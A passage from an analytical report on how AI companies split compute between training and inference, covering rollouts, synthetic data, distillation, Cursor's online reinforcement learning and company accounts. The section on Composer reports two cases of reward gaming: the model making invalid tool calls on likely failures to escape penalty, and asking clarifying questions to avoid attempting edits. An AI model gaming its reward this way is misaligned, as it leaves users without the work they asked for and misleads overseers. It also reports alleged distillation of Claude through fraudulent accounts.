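| Chen and colleagues, 235-billion-parameter model | 3 | 16 steps |
| Chen and colleagues, easy tasks | 1 | 16 steps |

*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes a much stricter limit of one update. The workers also receive new weights partway through an answer and keep the key-value cache that the old weights produced.

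Allowing a longer delay makes it easier to use distant or intermittent machines, but the safe amount depends on the task. When Apple doubled the maximum age of rollouts from 16 to 32 versions, the average step time fell from 75 seconds to 45 and the model learned about as much per step. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten samples, older rollouts slowed learning so much that training took longer overall.

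Model size also matters. At INTELLECT-2's delivery speed, sending DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters at one byte each would take about two and a half hours, compared with 18 minutes for one of R1-Zero's rounds. For models of that size, spare machines are much more useful if they share a fast network with the trainer.

### Matching the trainer's probabilities

To correct each update for the age of the rollouts, the trainer divides a token's probability under the current weights by its probability when the worker generated it. If the weights haven't changed, the ratio should be exactly 1, but Zhou and colleagues at Apple found that in practice it wasn't.

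The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Serving and training software add numbers in different orders because they divide the model between chips differently and combine different operations into single steps. The small errors can add up to noticeably different probabilities.

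Senghaas and colleagues report that the mismatch can crash a run several days after it starts. Their trainer ignores any token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5, and any rollout containing a token whose ratio is below 0.00001. INTELLECT-2 and RLAX recompute the workers' probabilities on the training side, which requires another forward pass of about 2N FLOP per token. Apple also made the trainer's forward pass match the serving software more closely. Together these measures slowed the whole process by less than 10%, because rollouts were the main bottleneck.

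Serving fleets can make the mismatch worse if they use lower precision to save money. Chen and colleagues generated rollouts in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit, which they call a common set-up. DeepSeek serves customers at the same precision it uses in training, which removes one source of error, although serving and training can still add numbers in different orders.

### The H20 as a training chip

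If rollouts can run on serving hardware, chips that are good only at inference can still contribute to training. This matters for export controls because the United States has restricted China's access to chips with fast arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with slow arithmetic but ample memory bandwidth.

In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, arithmetic became the bottleneck on an H100 at a batch of about 300 requests. A chip with the same memory speed but 15% of the arithmetic speed, the H20's ratio, reaches that point at about 45 requests. Below that batch size, it generates tokens as fast as the H100. Updating weights depends mainly on arithmetic, so it could take almost seven times as long on the slower chip.

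A company could therefore combine the two types of chip. Suppose it has 1,000 H800s that spend three-quarters of their time on rollouts and the rest on updates. If it moved all the rollouts to H20s, the H800s could spend all their time on updates and support four times as much reinforcement learning. The rollouts would then need about 3,000 H20s, assuming each generates text as fast as an H800.

Patel and AJ made a similar argument in June 2025 about the US ban on H20 sales to China, which was then in force. They said the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, and that the ban hurt Chinese reinforcement learning as well as Chinese services. They expected little short-term effect, because reinforcement learning still used only tens of thousands of chips.

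The H20's advantage also shrinks when models use tools. Each tool call returns text that the model has to read, and reading depends more on arithmetic speed than writing does. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the average number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51, which shifted the work towards reading. The case for the H20 is therefore strongest for long written reasoning, as in R1-Zero, and weaker for the programming agents that companies now train.

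### What idle hours cost

Patel and AJ report that at least one AI lab uses idle serving clusters to generate synthetic data. They describe this computation as effectively free, because a company has to own enough chips for its busiest hour anyway.

DeepSeek puts the cost of serving at $87,072 a day, counting only the 226.75 nodes that were serving on average, at $2 per chip-hour. Including all 278 nodes around the clock would raise the cost to $106,752. DeepSeek's method counts the difference of $19,680 a day as research, while Patel and AJ's counts it as serving. An outsider who classified the whole fleet as inference would miss the 18% of its time that went to other work, and a forecast that fixes the split in advance would have the same problem.

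Using serving nodes for research is cheap only during hours when customers don't want them. At R1's full prices, DeepSeek's theoretical revenue was about $103 for each hour a node spent serving, compared with $16 in rent. Its actual revenue was much lower, but taking a busy node from customers could still cost far more than the rent. DeepSeek also offers discounts at night, so some of the hours it gives to research might otherwise earn money. And if a company buys extra serving chips because it plans to train on them at night, part of the purchase is an investment in training.

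Synthetic data suits these hours better than rollouts do. The model that writes it can keep the same weights, and the trainer usually doesn't need the probability of each token. No weight update has to wait for the slowest answer, so the company can stop generating data when customers return and resume the next night.

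## phi-4 and Kimi K2: paying one model to write another's training data

A developer can generate synthetic data months before the training run that uses it, and on different machines, so counting only the training run's compute leaves out the compute used to generate the data. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, for example, include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation. Researchers call the model that writes the text the teacher and the model that trains on it the student.

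### How Microsoft made phi-4's training data

Microsoft trained phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, mainly on text that other models had written. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes about 50 types of synthetic dataset. Most began with seeds, passages that Microsoft had selected from web pages, books and code for their reasoning and educational value. Models turned the seeds into exercises, discussions and worked solutions over several rounds of prompting, in some of which a model criticised and rewrote its own draft. For programming, a model read existing code and wrote instructions that could have led to it. Microsoft kept the instructions and code only if code regenerated from those instructions closely matched the original.

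Microsoft filtered questions collected from websites differently. A model answered each question several times. Microsoft dropped questions whose answers all agreed, because they were too easy, and questions whose answers were entirely inconsistent, because they were too hard or too vague. It treated the most common answer to each remaining question as the correct one.

phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens in total:

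| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web pages rewritten by models | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The two fully synthetic rows make up 55% of the training but only 580 billion unique tokens. (Elsewhere Abdin and colleagues put the synthetic total at about 400 billion.)

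phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as its teacher, on graduate-level science (56.1% to 50.6% on GPQA) and competition mathematics (80.4% to 74.6%). On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0% and GPT-4o scored 39.4%. Microsoft also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It beat the previous phi model on most tests but scored 14.8 points lower on trivia, which is why phi-4's mixture still includes ordinary web pages.

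Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's data took about 25% of its pre-training compute budget. Epoch calls the model a relatively extreme example because so much of its training text was synthetic.

### What a generated token costs

If the teacher has Nt active parameters and the student has Ns, the 2N and 6N rules give the cost of writing a token relative to one training pass:

2Nt / 6Ns = Nt / (3Ns)

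When the teacher and student are the same size, generating the data takes one-third as much compute as training on it, the same ratio as for rollouts. A teacher three times the student's size uses as much compute as the training pass, and one ten times the student's size uses 3.3 times as much.

Developers also discard some of the text and train on the rest more than once. If a developer keeps a fraction k of the tokens and trains on each of them e times, the ratio becomes Nt / (3Ns × k × e). For a teacher ten times the student's size, this gives:

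| | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the text | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| Keeps half | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Keeps a fifth | 16.7 | 3.3 |

The formula also gives a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. The 6N rule puts phi-4's pre-training at about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A quarter of that is enough to generate 580 billion tokens with a teacher that has about 180 billion active parameters, or 400 billion tokens with one that has about 260 billion. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size. The calculation ignores discarded text and the seeds the teacher had to read, so a smaller teacher would fit the estimate too.

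phi-4 trained on each synthetic token 9.5 times on average. If Microsoft had generated fresh text for every pass with the same 180-billion-parameter teacher, the writing would have taken about 2.4 times as much compute as pre-training. Repetition didn't seem to hurt. In smaller experiments with a fixed number of training tokens, models that saw a synthetic dataset 12 times did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than models that saw it four times and read more new web pages instead.

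In one of phi-4's post-training methods, Microsoft used nearly all the generated text only to measure probabilities and did not train on it. Some tokens in a solution greatly change its chance of success. To find them, Microsoft had a model complete the solution many times from different points and checked how often it got the right answer. In a published illustration, GPT-4o wrote 529 completions from each point. Microsoft then trained phi-4 to prefer a single token that raised the chance of success over one that lowered it.

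When the student is very small, generating its training data can take more compute than training it, even if the developer keeps all the generated text. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes a corpus of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens based on Wikipedia articles. A fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model wrote the questions. If models of that size wrote the whole corpus, generation took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Training a 600-million-parameter student on the corpus for about two passes took less than a third of that. The student came within five points of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of about the same size trained on at least 80 times as many tokens. Counting the compute used to generate the corpus reduces the student's compute saving over Qwen3-0.6B but doesn't eliminate it.

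All these ratios compare FLOP. If the teacher ran at 10% utilisation and the student at 40%, phi-4's 25% would represent as much chip time as all of pre-training.

### BeyondWeb: small models that rewrite web pages

Having a small model rephrase existing text takes less compute. The source text supplies the facts, so the model only has to write clearly. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) describes BeyondWeb, a method of this kind from the data company DatologyAI. Its models turn web pages into question-and-answer pairs, for example, or rewrite them as lessons.

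An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks. The same model averaged 56.6% with RedPajama, a lightly filtered collection of web text, and 61.1% with a mixture that included Nvidia's synthetic data. With BeyondWeb, the model matched its final RedPajama score after 23.2 billion tokens. Training was 7.7 times as fast as with RedPajama and 2.7 times as fast as with the Nvidia mixture.

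The larger figure overstates the benefit of rephrasing because DatologyAI also started from better web pages. The company also has an interest in the result because it sells its data service. In a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% when trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text, and 49.2% when trained once on that text and once on a rephrased version.

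Maini and colleagues also varied the size of the rephrasing model. The last column applies the Nt/(3Ns) ratio to their 1-billion-parameter student:

| Rephrasing model | Student's score | Cost of writing a token, relative to one training pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0 |
| 1 billion parameters | 47.3% | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| 8 billion | 49.2% | 2.7 |

Increasing the rephrasing model from 3 to 8 billion parameters added 0.4 points and took 2.7 times as much compute to write the data. The model's general ability also mattered little. Of four model families, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training data.

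In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), a researcher at Nvidia, adds the compute used to write the synthetic data to the comparison with RedPajama. An 8-billion-parameter rephraser would raise the compute for the BeyondWeb run by 33%, to 17% of the compute for the RedPajama run. A 3-billion-parameter rephraser would raise it by 13%, to 14% of the RedPajama compute. Tramel assumes that all 23.2 billion tokens were synthetic. If only 40% were, as in the mixtures that Maini and colleagues describe for comparing datasets, the increases would fall to 13% and 5%. In either case, a modest amount of inference replaced a much larger amount of training and produced an equally good model.

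### Kimi K2: generated tools, tasks and grading rubrics

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 32 billion active parameters, pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot also rephrased training text and tested how much additional rephrasing helps. An early version of the model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one rephrased version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten rephrased versions. The last two runs used about the same amount of training, but the second required generating ten times as much text for a gain of 1.5 points. In practice, Moonshot rephrased each large collection at most twice.

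For post-training, Moonshot wanted examples of a model using software tools over many steps, which are rare on the web. It collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 others, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then generated thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and set of tools. Models wrote tasks for the agents and a rubric defining success for each task.

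To produce an example, one model plays the agent and another plays a user with a particular personality and way of speaking. A third simulates the tools, tracking what each call has changed and sometimes making a call fail. A judge model then checks the whole exchange against the rubric, and Moonshot keeps only the successful attempts. For programming tasks, Moonshot runs real code in sandboxes, since a simulation may be wrong about what a program does.

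The Nt/(3Ns) ratio doesn't cover this well, because much of the generation goes into tools, tasks and judgements that may never become training text. Epoch AI cites Kimi K2 as a case that the usual rules for counting FLOP don't neatly capture. But the compute involved was probably small. Moonshot reports tens of thousands of examples. If there were 50,000 examples of 20,000 tokens each, and models generated ten tokens for each one kept, a teacher of Kimi K2's size would have needed about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02% of Kimi K2's pre-training compute.

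Moonshot also used synthetic environments in reinforcement learning, where the model makes new attempts at the tasks. A company can therefore generate an environment's tools and tasks once and reuse them to produce rollouts for several later models.

Kimi K2 also graded its own responses during reinforcement learning. On tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, it compared responses in pairs and used rubrics to rank them. This grading is inference that produces scores used in training, and it adds to the compute needed for each rollout.

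### Llama 4 and distillation within a company

Meta trained its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from the larger Llama 4 Behemoth. In this kind of distillation, the teacher processes existing text, without having to generate any, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The student learns to match those probabilities. The teacher's forward pass still takes 2Nt FLOP per token, so the Nt/(3Ns) ratio applies, but processing existing text uses the chips much more efficiently than generating new text.

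Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" one of the models, Maverick. This usually means that the student learns while the teacher is still in training. The teacher already runs a forward pass over the text for its own training, so producing the probabilities the student learns from may take almost no extra compute.

Epoch AI separates the compute used in distillation into training the student, running the teacher to generate predictions, and training the teacher. Regulations typically count only the student's training, which can leave out most of the compute. For example, DistilBERT, a 2019 language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

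Developers distil models mainly because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. So although all the compute in Meta's distillation belongs to R&D, it was largely meant to reduce deployment spending. It would count as capability spending only if it also improved Meta's best model.

### Reinforcement learning from saved rollouts

Synthetic data seems to last longer than rollouts, because a developer can store it and use it for many models, while reinforcement learning normally discards each batch of rollouts after the update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the discarded text is still useful.

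They ran reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and saved every rollout. The main experiment used mathematics problems and ran for 1,000 steps of 4,096 rollouts each. They then trained the original model on the saved text in the same order, with one update per batch. This second training used ordinary next-token prediction without the scores, so it treated right and wrong answers alike.

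The new model's scores stayed close to the original's throughout, with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Wrong answers did little harm because the new model was learning to write like the improved model, which made fewer mistakes as the run went on.

Repeating the reinforcement-learning updates on the saved rollouts worked much worse. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose at first and then fell almost to zero by step 100. A standard correction for old rollouts delayed the collapse until about step 600. Each update partly pushes the model away from its average behaviour. This push cancels out when the model generated the rollouts itself, but if it differs even slightly from the model that did, the push increases the difference.

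The order of the batches mattered too. When Sheng and colleagues replayed them backwards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the model reached the earliest rollouts. This suggested that the late rollouts contained most of what the model had learned, so the team tried training on the last batch alone, 0.1% of the total. Repeated passes over it brought the 1.7-billion-parameter model to within one point of the original's final score on three benchmarks. On the logic puzzles, the untrained model was 71.9 points behind, and training on the last batch reduced the gap to 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the full archive. A 360-million-parameter model needed the last 50 batches to come equally close on school mathematics.

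In one of these tests, 100 updates on the last batch were enough. If each update covered the whole batch and rollouts were equally long throughout, this would take 7.5% of the original run's FLOP (100 updates at 6N per token, compared with 1,000 steps at 8N). The reduction in chip time would be larger, because the second training run generates no rollouts. Most of the original compute therefore went into finding better answers, which later models can learn from using far less compute.

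Other models can use the archive too. Sheng and colleagues trained one model on rollouts from a mathematics specialist and a logic-puzzle specialist, and it nearly matched both. On two mathematics tests, a student with 600 million parameters did about as well after training on the larger model's archive as after training on fresh answers from the finished model, though results on harder tests were mixed. DeepSeek had already done something similar when it used R1-Zero's solutions to start training R1. The experiments on saved rollouts used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and every student came from the same model family as its teacher, so the method may work less well between very different models.

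### How much synthetic data developers now use

The amount of synthetic text used for training has grown quickly, from 7 billion tokens for Microsoft's phi-1 in 2023 to about 400 billion for phi-4 and 1.9 trillion for Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, according to Tramel. A 12-billion-parameter model wrote the Nvidia text, and Tramel estimates that this took 15% as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter student on the whole dataset.

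*K2-Horizon* (2026), published in November by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is the newest large disclosure. It describes a family of six models unrelated to Kimi K2. The institute generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training data, about 25 times phi-4's total. The data includes worked reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million invented programming tasks.

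Unlike Microsoft, the institute left most of this text unchecked. It didn't compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the code. It argues that the model learns from each token separately. If a solution contains "2+2=5", the 5 is wrong, but the model still learns something useful from the tokens around it. Keeping flawed text also saves the compute needed to generate replacements.

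Tramel estimates that generating a billion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model on H100s costs $46 to $87. At that price, 10 trillion tokens would cost about $460,000 to $870,000, or less than $40,000 with a 3-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. A university can now afford to rephrase text at this scale, though using large teacher models that reason at length would cost far more.

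### Charging the teacher's compute to its students

Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Suppose that a teacher with 30 billion active parameters wrote the 10 trillion synthetic ones (the size is hypothetical). The writing would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and its importance would depend on which student had to carry the cost:

| Student | Pre-training FLOP | Teacher's writing, charged in full |
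|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion parameters | 5.0 × 10^23 | 120% |
| 36 billion, about 4.7 billion active | 6.2 × 10^23 | 97% |
| 7 billion | 9.2 × 10^23 | 65% |
| 32 billion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 14% |
| All four together | 6.3 × 10^24 | 9.5% |

Counting the full amount toward each model shows how much compute it would take to build that model from scratch. But anyone who then adds up the four models' totals counts the writing four times, and the 9.5% becomes 38%. Counting it all toward the first student avoids this but understates the compute behind the later ones. Dividing it among the students gives the right total, but each model's share falls whenever the developer trains another one on the same text.

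The teacher's own training raises the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI would presumably have trained GPT-4o whether or not Microsoft made phi-4, so counting that training as part of phi-4's compute would greatly overstate what phi-4 added to the industry's total. But leaving it out hides that Microsoft's method required a model like GPT-4o. Maini and colleagues extended this chain of dependence by testing phi-4 as a rephrasing model, so a full account of their student's compute would include phi-4's training, GPT-4o's writing for phi-4 and GPT-4o's training. Saved rollouts also extend the chain, because one reinforcement-learning run can supply data for models the developer hasn't yet planned.

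The simplest way to measure a company's total R&D compute is to count each chip-hour once, in the period when the chip ran, without dividing it among models. This works as long as the same company owns the teacher and the student. If a developer pays for access to another company's model, or distils a rival's product, the teacher's owner may record the generation as serving a customer while the developer records the bill as research. An analyst who adds the owner's inference to the developer's R&D then counts the same computation twice, and one who looks only at the owner's accounts will classify it all as deployment.

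## Cursor: customers' sessions used as training rollouts

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, trains some of those models on its customers' sessions. A model writes code for a customer, the customer keeps or rejects it, and Cursor turns that reaction into a score for training. The same code serves the customer and acts as a training rollout, so even a complete log of what each chip did would not show whether to count the compute used to generate it as training or inference.

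### Tab: 400 million requests a day

Cursor's Tab feature guesses a programmer's next edit. Its model runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the guess, and the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether users accept its guesses.

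In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of success. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to edits elsewhere in the code.

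In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a competing product, used a separate small model to score each suggestion on 11 features and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself, to use what the model had already learned about code.

Cursor has to release each version to users to get fresh rollouts for the next update. Releasing a version and collecting users' reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests at its average rate. That is about five or six times the number of rollouts in R1-Zero's whole run, though each Tab request is far shorter and some users don't allow Cursor to train on their data.

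The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out bad suggestions. If users had accepted 30% of suggestions before, for example, the number of rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30%. Programmers benefit from fewer distractions, but the result doesn't show that the model can solve harder problems.

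### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loop for Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version automatically and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

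Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions with live users. The model's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. The quality gains are small for a method that needs billions of tokens per cycle. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or the number of cycles behind these results.

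The customers' sessions supply the rollouts, however, so Cursor's only extra work is the updates, the tests and the data handling. Under the 2N and 6N rules, this saves a quarter of the FLOP of ordinary reinforcement learning. It could save most of the chip time, since rollouts took 66 to 91% of the time in the runs that He and Gao and their colleagues measured.

Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated programming environments. These can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, so Cursor also uses real sessions. In real sessions, it is harder to tell a good answer from an easy request, because a customer normally sees one answer, while a trainer with its own tasks can make 16 attempts at each and compare them. The model also has to try different approaches to learn, and in a live product, customers get the bad results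 when those approaches fail.

### Rewards that Composer gamed

Models in reinforcement learning often find ways to raise their score without doing the task better. Jackson and colleagues report two cases with Composer.

Cursor originally discarded any session in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures.

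In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so the model risked no penalty by making none. It began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting difficult changes, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because customers who want their work done will object. Those objections only help if the reward captures them, and in both of these cases it didn't. Someone at Cursor had to find and fix each fault while customers were already using the faulty versions.

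### Accounting for tokens with two uses

When customers' sessions are used as training rollouts, the same chip-hours can count as both training and inference. For example, a hypothetical company spends 80 chip-hours answering customers and 20 updating weights, and it trains on half of the answers. Training's share is 20% if an analyst counts only the chip-hours added for training, but 60% if the analyst also counts the 40 serving hours that produced rollouts. Serving still accounts for 80%, so in the second case the two shares add up to 140%.

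The 20% figure is better for estimating what the company spends on improving its models, because it would have generated the answers for customers anyway. The 60% figure is more useful for comparing its reinforcement learning with that of a lab that generates all its own rollouts. A forecaster who assumes that rollouts must fit within the 20% will underestimate how much reinforcement learning the company can do.

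### SpaceX and Grok 4.5

SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). The product has been called Grok Build since late November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Before the purchase closed, the two companies had trained a model together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a training mixture that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering existing software and programmers' exchanges with AI agents. Here the customers' sessions were stored examples, while the reinforcement learning took place in specially built environments. Much of the data may be code that people wrote, so we can't tell from the total how many tokens a model had generated for customers.

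Cursor also sells access to other companies' models, so records of its sessions can contain those models' output. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, warned that this output could be valuable training data for Grok. In August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, and cites Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated them. In October, The Information reported another concern in *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation suggests that even Cursor's own engineers could not immediately tell where its data had gone, though it is not evidence that the data reached SpaceX.

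### MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude

A company can also train on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

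Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

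MiniMax concentrated on Claude's programming and tool use. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which is the scoring step of reinforcement learning. Those grades would have helped train another model even if none of Claude's output became training text.

These requests looked like ordinary deployment, and Anthropic had to analyse network addresses, payment patterns and prompt content to find out which ones served a competitor's training.

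The amount of computation was probably small. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged 2,000 to 10,000 generated tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic counts only exchanges), they totaled 26 to 130 billion tokens. The LMSYS system that served DeepSeek's model could generate that many in about 2,600 to 13,000 chip-hours, compared with the 101,000 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Claude may need several times as much computation per token, and processing long prompts would add more.

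Its value to MiniMax could still have been large, because the student model learns from good answers without repeating the training that made them possible. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' progress depends in significant part on such extraction. It has an interest in that conclusion, which it uses to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax used an unusually large share of its research computing for final training runs, which would fit a company that copies, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

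Distillation and customer data can also combine to link the training of several models. Composer 2 and 2.5 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Anthropic doesn't specify which Kimi models were trained on Claude's answers. If K2.5 was one of them, answers that Anthropic recorded as deployment helped to shape Composer. Composer's sessions with customers may then have been used to train Grok 4.5.

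### Which conversations companies may use

Cursor's loop would matter far more to estimates of AI spending if companies' terms didn't bar them from training on much of what they serve. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT is trained on users' conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* limits this default to personal accounts.

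Anthropic adopted a similar policy in 2025, heise online's *Opt-out required* reported. It had previously stood out for not training on such conversations. The setting allows training unless the user changes it, according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*. Cursor's users choose through a setting called Privacy Mode, according to the company's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, and a ConductAtlas record from September 2026 shows the same rule in force after the sale to SpaceX.

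| | May be used for training | Not used by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, unless the user opts out | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and developers' access through the API |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those accounts, unless the user opts out | Enterprise and API customers |
| Cursor | Sessions with Privacy Mode off | Sessions with Privacy Mode on |

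These exclusions probably remove some of the most useful material. Developers most want their models to learn long professional tasks, and many of these take place in business accounts. Cursor turns on Privacy Mode automatically for Business and Enterprise customers, according to Equal Experts' 2025 product guide, *Cursor*.

### Weak signals and old sessions

To be useful for training, a conversation needs feedback as well as permission. Programmers give Cursor unusually clear feedback because they either keep the code or remove it. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may leave without any sign of whether the answer was right. Even Cursor describes its signal as noisy and needs very large batches to make progress.

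Feedback will also arrive more slowly as tasks get longer. Composer's users now usually react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, since the user will judge finished work. A five-hour cycle would be too short to collect reactions to many such tasks, so Cursor would have to wait longer between updates or train on an older version's work.

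Old sessions probably lose much of their value for reinforcement learning, as saved rollouts did in experiments by Sheng and colleagues. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. Within months, it will have replaced the models that produced most of those chats. Old chats can still supply realistic tasks for new rollouts, or examples of good answers, but the company then has to pay to generate the rollouts or select the examples.

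A company that trained on every answer would also need chips for the weight updates. Under the illustrative utilisation figures from the discussion of DeepSeek-R1, each chip-hour of generated text would require between 0.3 and 1 chip-hour of updates, so the training fleet would have to be between about a third of the size of the serving fleet and the same size. Cursor seems to use only part of the data it could. Jackson and colleagues mention trillions of tokens of customer use, while each training cycle takes in billions. At ten billion tokens per cycle, continuous training would take about three weeks to process one trillion.

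For these reasons, most of the tokens that companies serve are probably not used for training. Cursor is well suited to training on customers' sessions because users' reactions are clear, tasks are short, and the company can release a new model several times a day.

### Customers' data and customers' money

Serving customers also helps research by bringing in revenue, but a user can supply revenue or training data without supplying both. A business can pay for Cursor and keep its data out of training by turning Privacy Mode on, while free users supply data when Privacy Mode is off.

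The two also enter a company's accounts differently. At Grok 4.5's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $6 million. If the company spends some of that on experiments, its R&D compute already includes the chips that run them. Counting the serving as capability spending because it paid for the experiments would count the same contribution twice, and the same reasoning would apply to almost any profitable service. Only the part of serving that supplies rollouts, grades or training text blurs the line between training and inference compute.

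## OpenAI, MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic: what their accounts show

Company accounts sort computation by purpose, so they could in principle show how much is used to improve models, regardless of which operation the chips perform. Few AI companies have published usable figures. OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from documents that journalists saw. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Anthropic filed a prospectus that October.

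### OpenAI's $7 billion in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. The Information and The New York Times had reported $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". The $1 billion was therefore only the part of the research cost charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the figure to $2 billion. That brings the total to $6.8 billion, including $5 billion for R&D, which combines training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

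The two-year schedule is a guess, but it has little effect on the result. R&D makes up 74% of the $6.8 billion. A three-year schedule would raise that share to 77%, and taking the $1 billion at face value would lower it to 69%.

The documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. They also presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Working out how the world's use of OpenAI's models divides between research and service would require adding that spending to the inference side, and nobody has published the figure.

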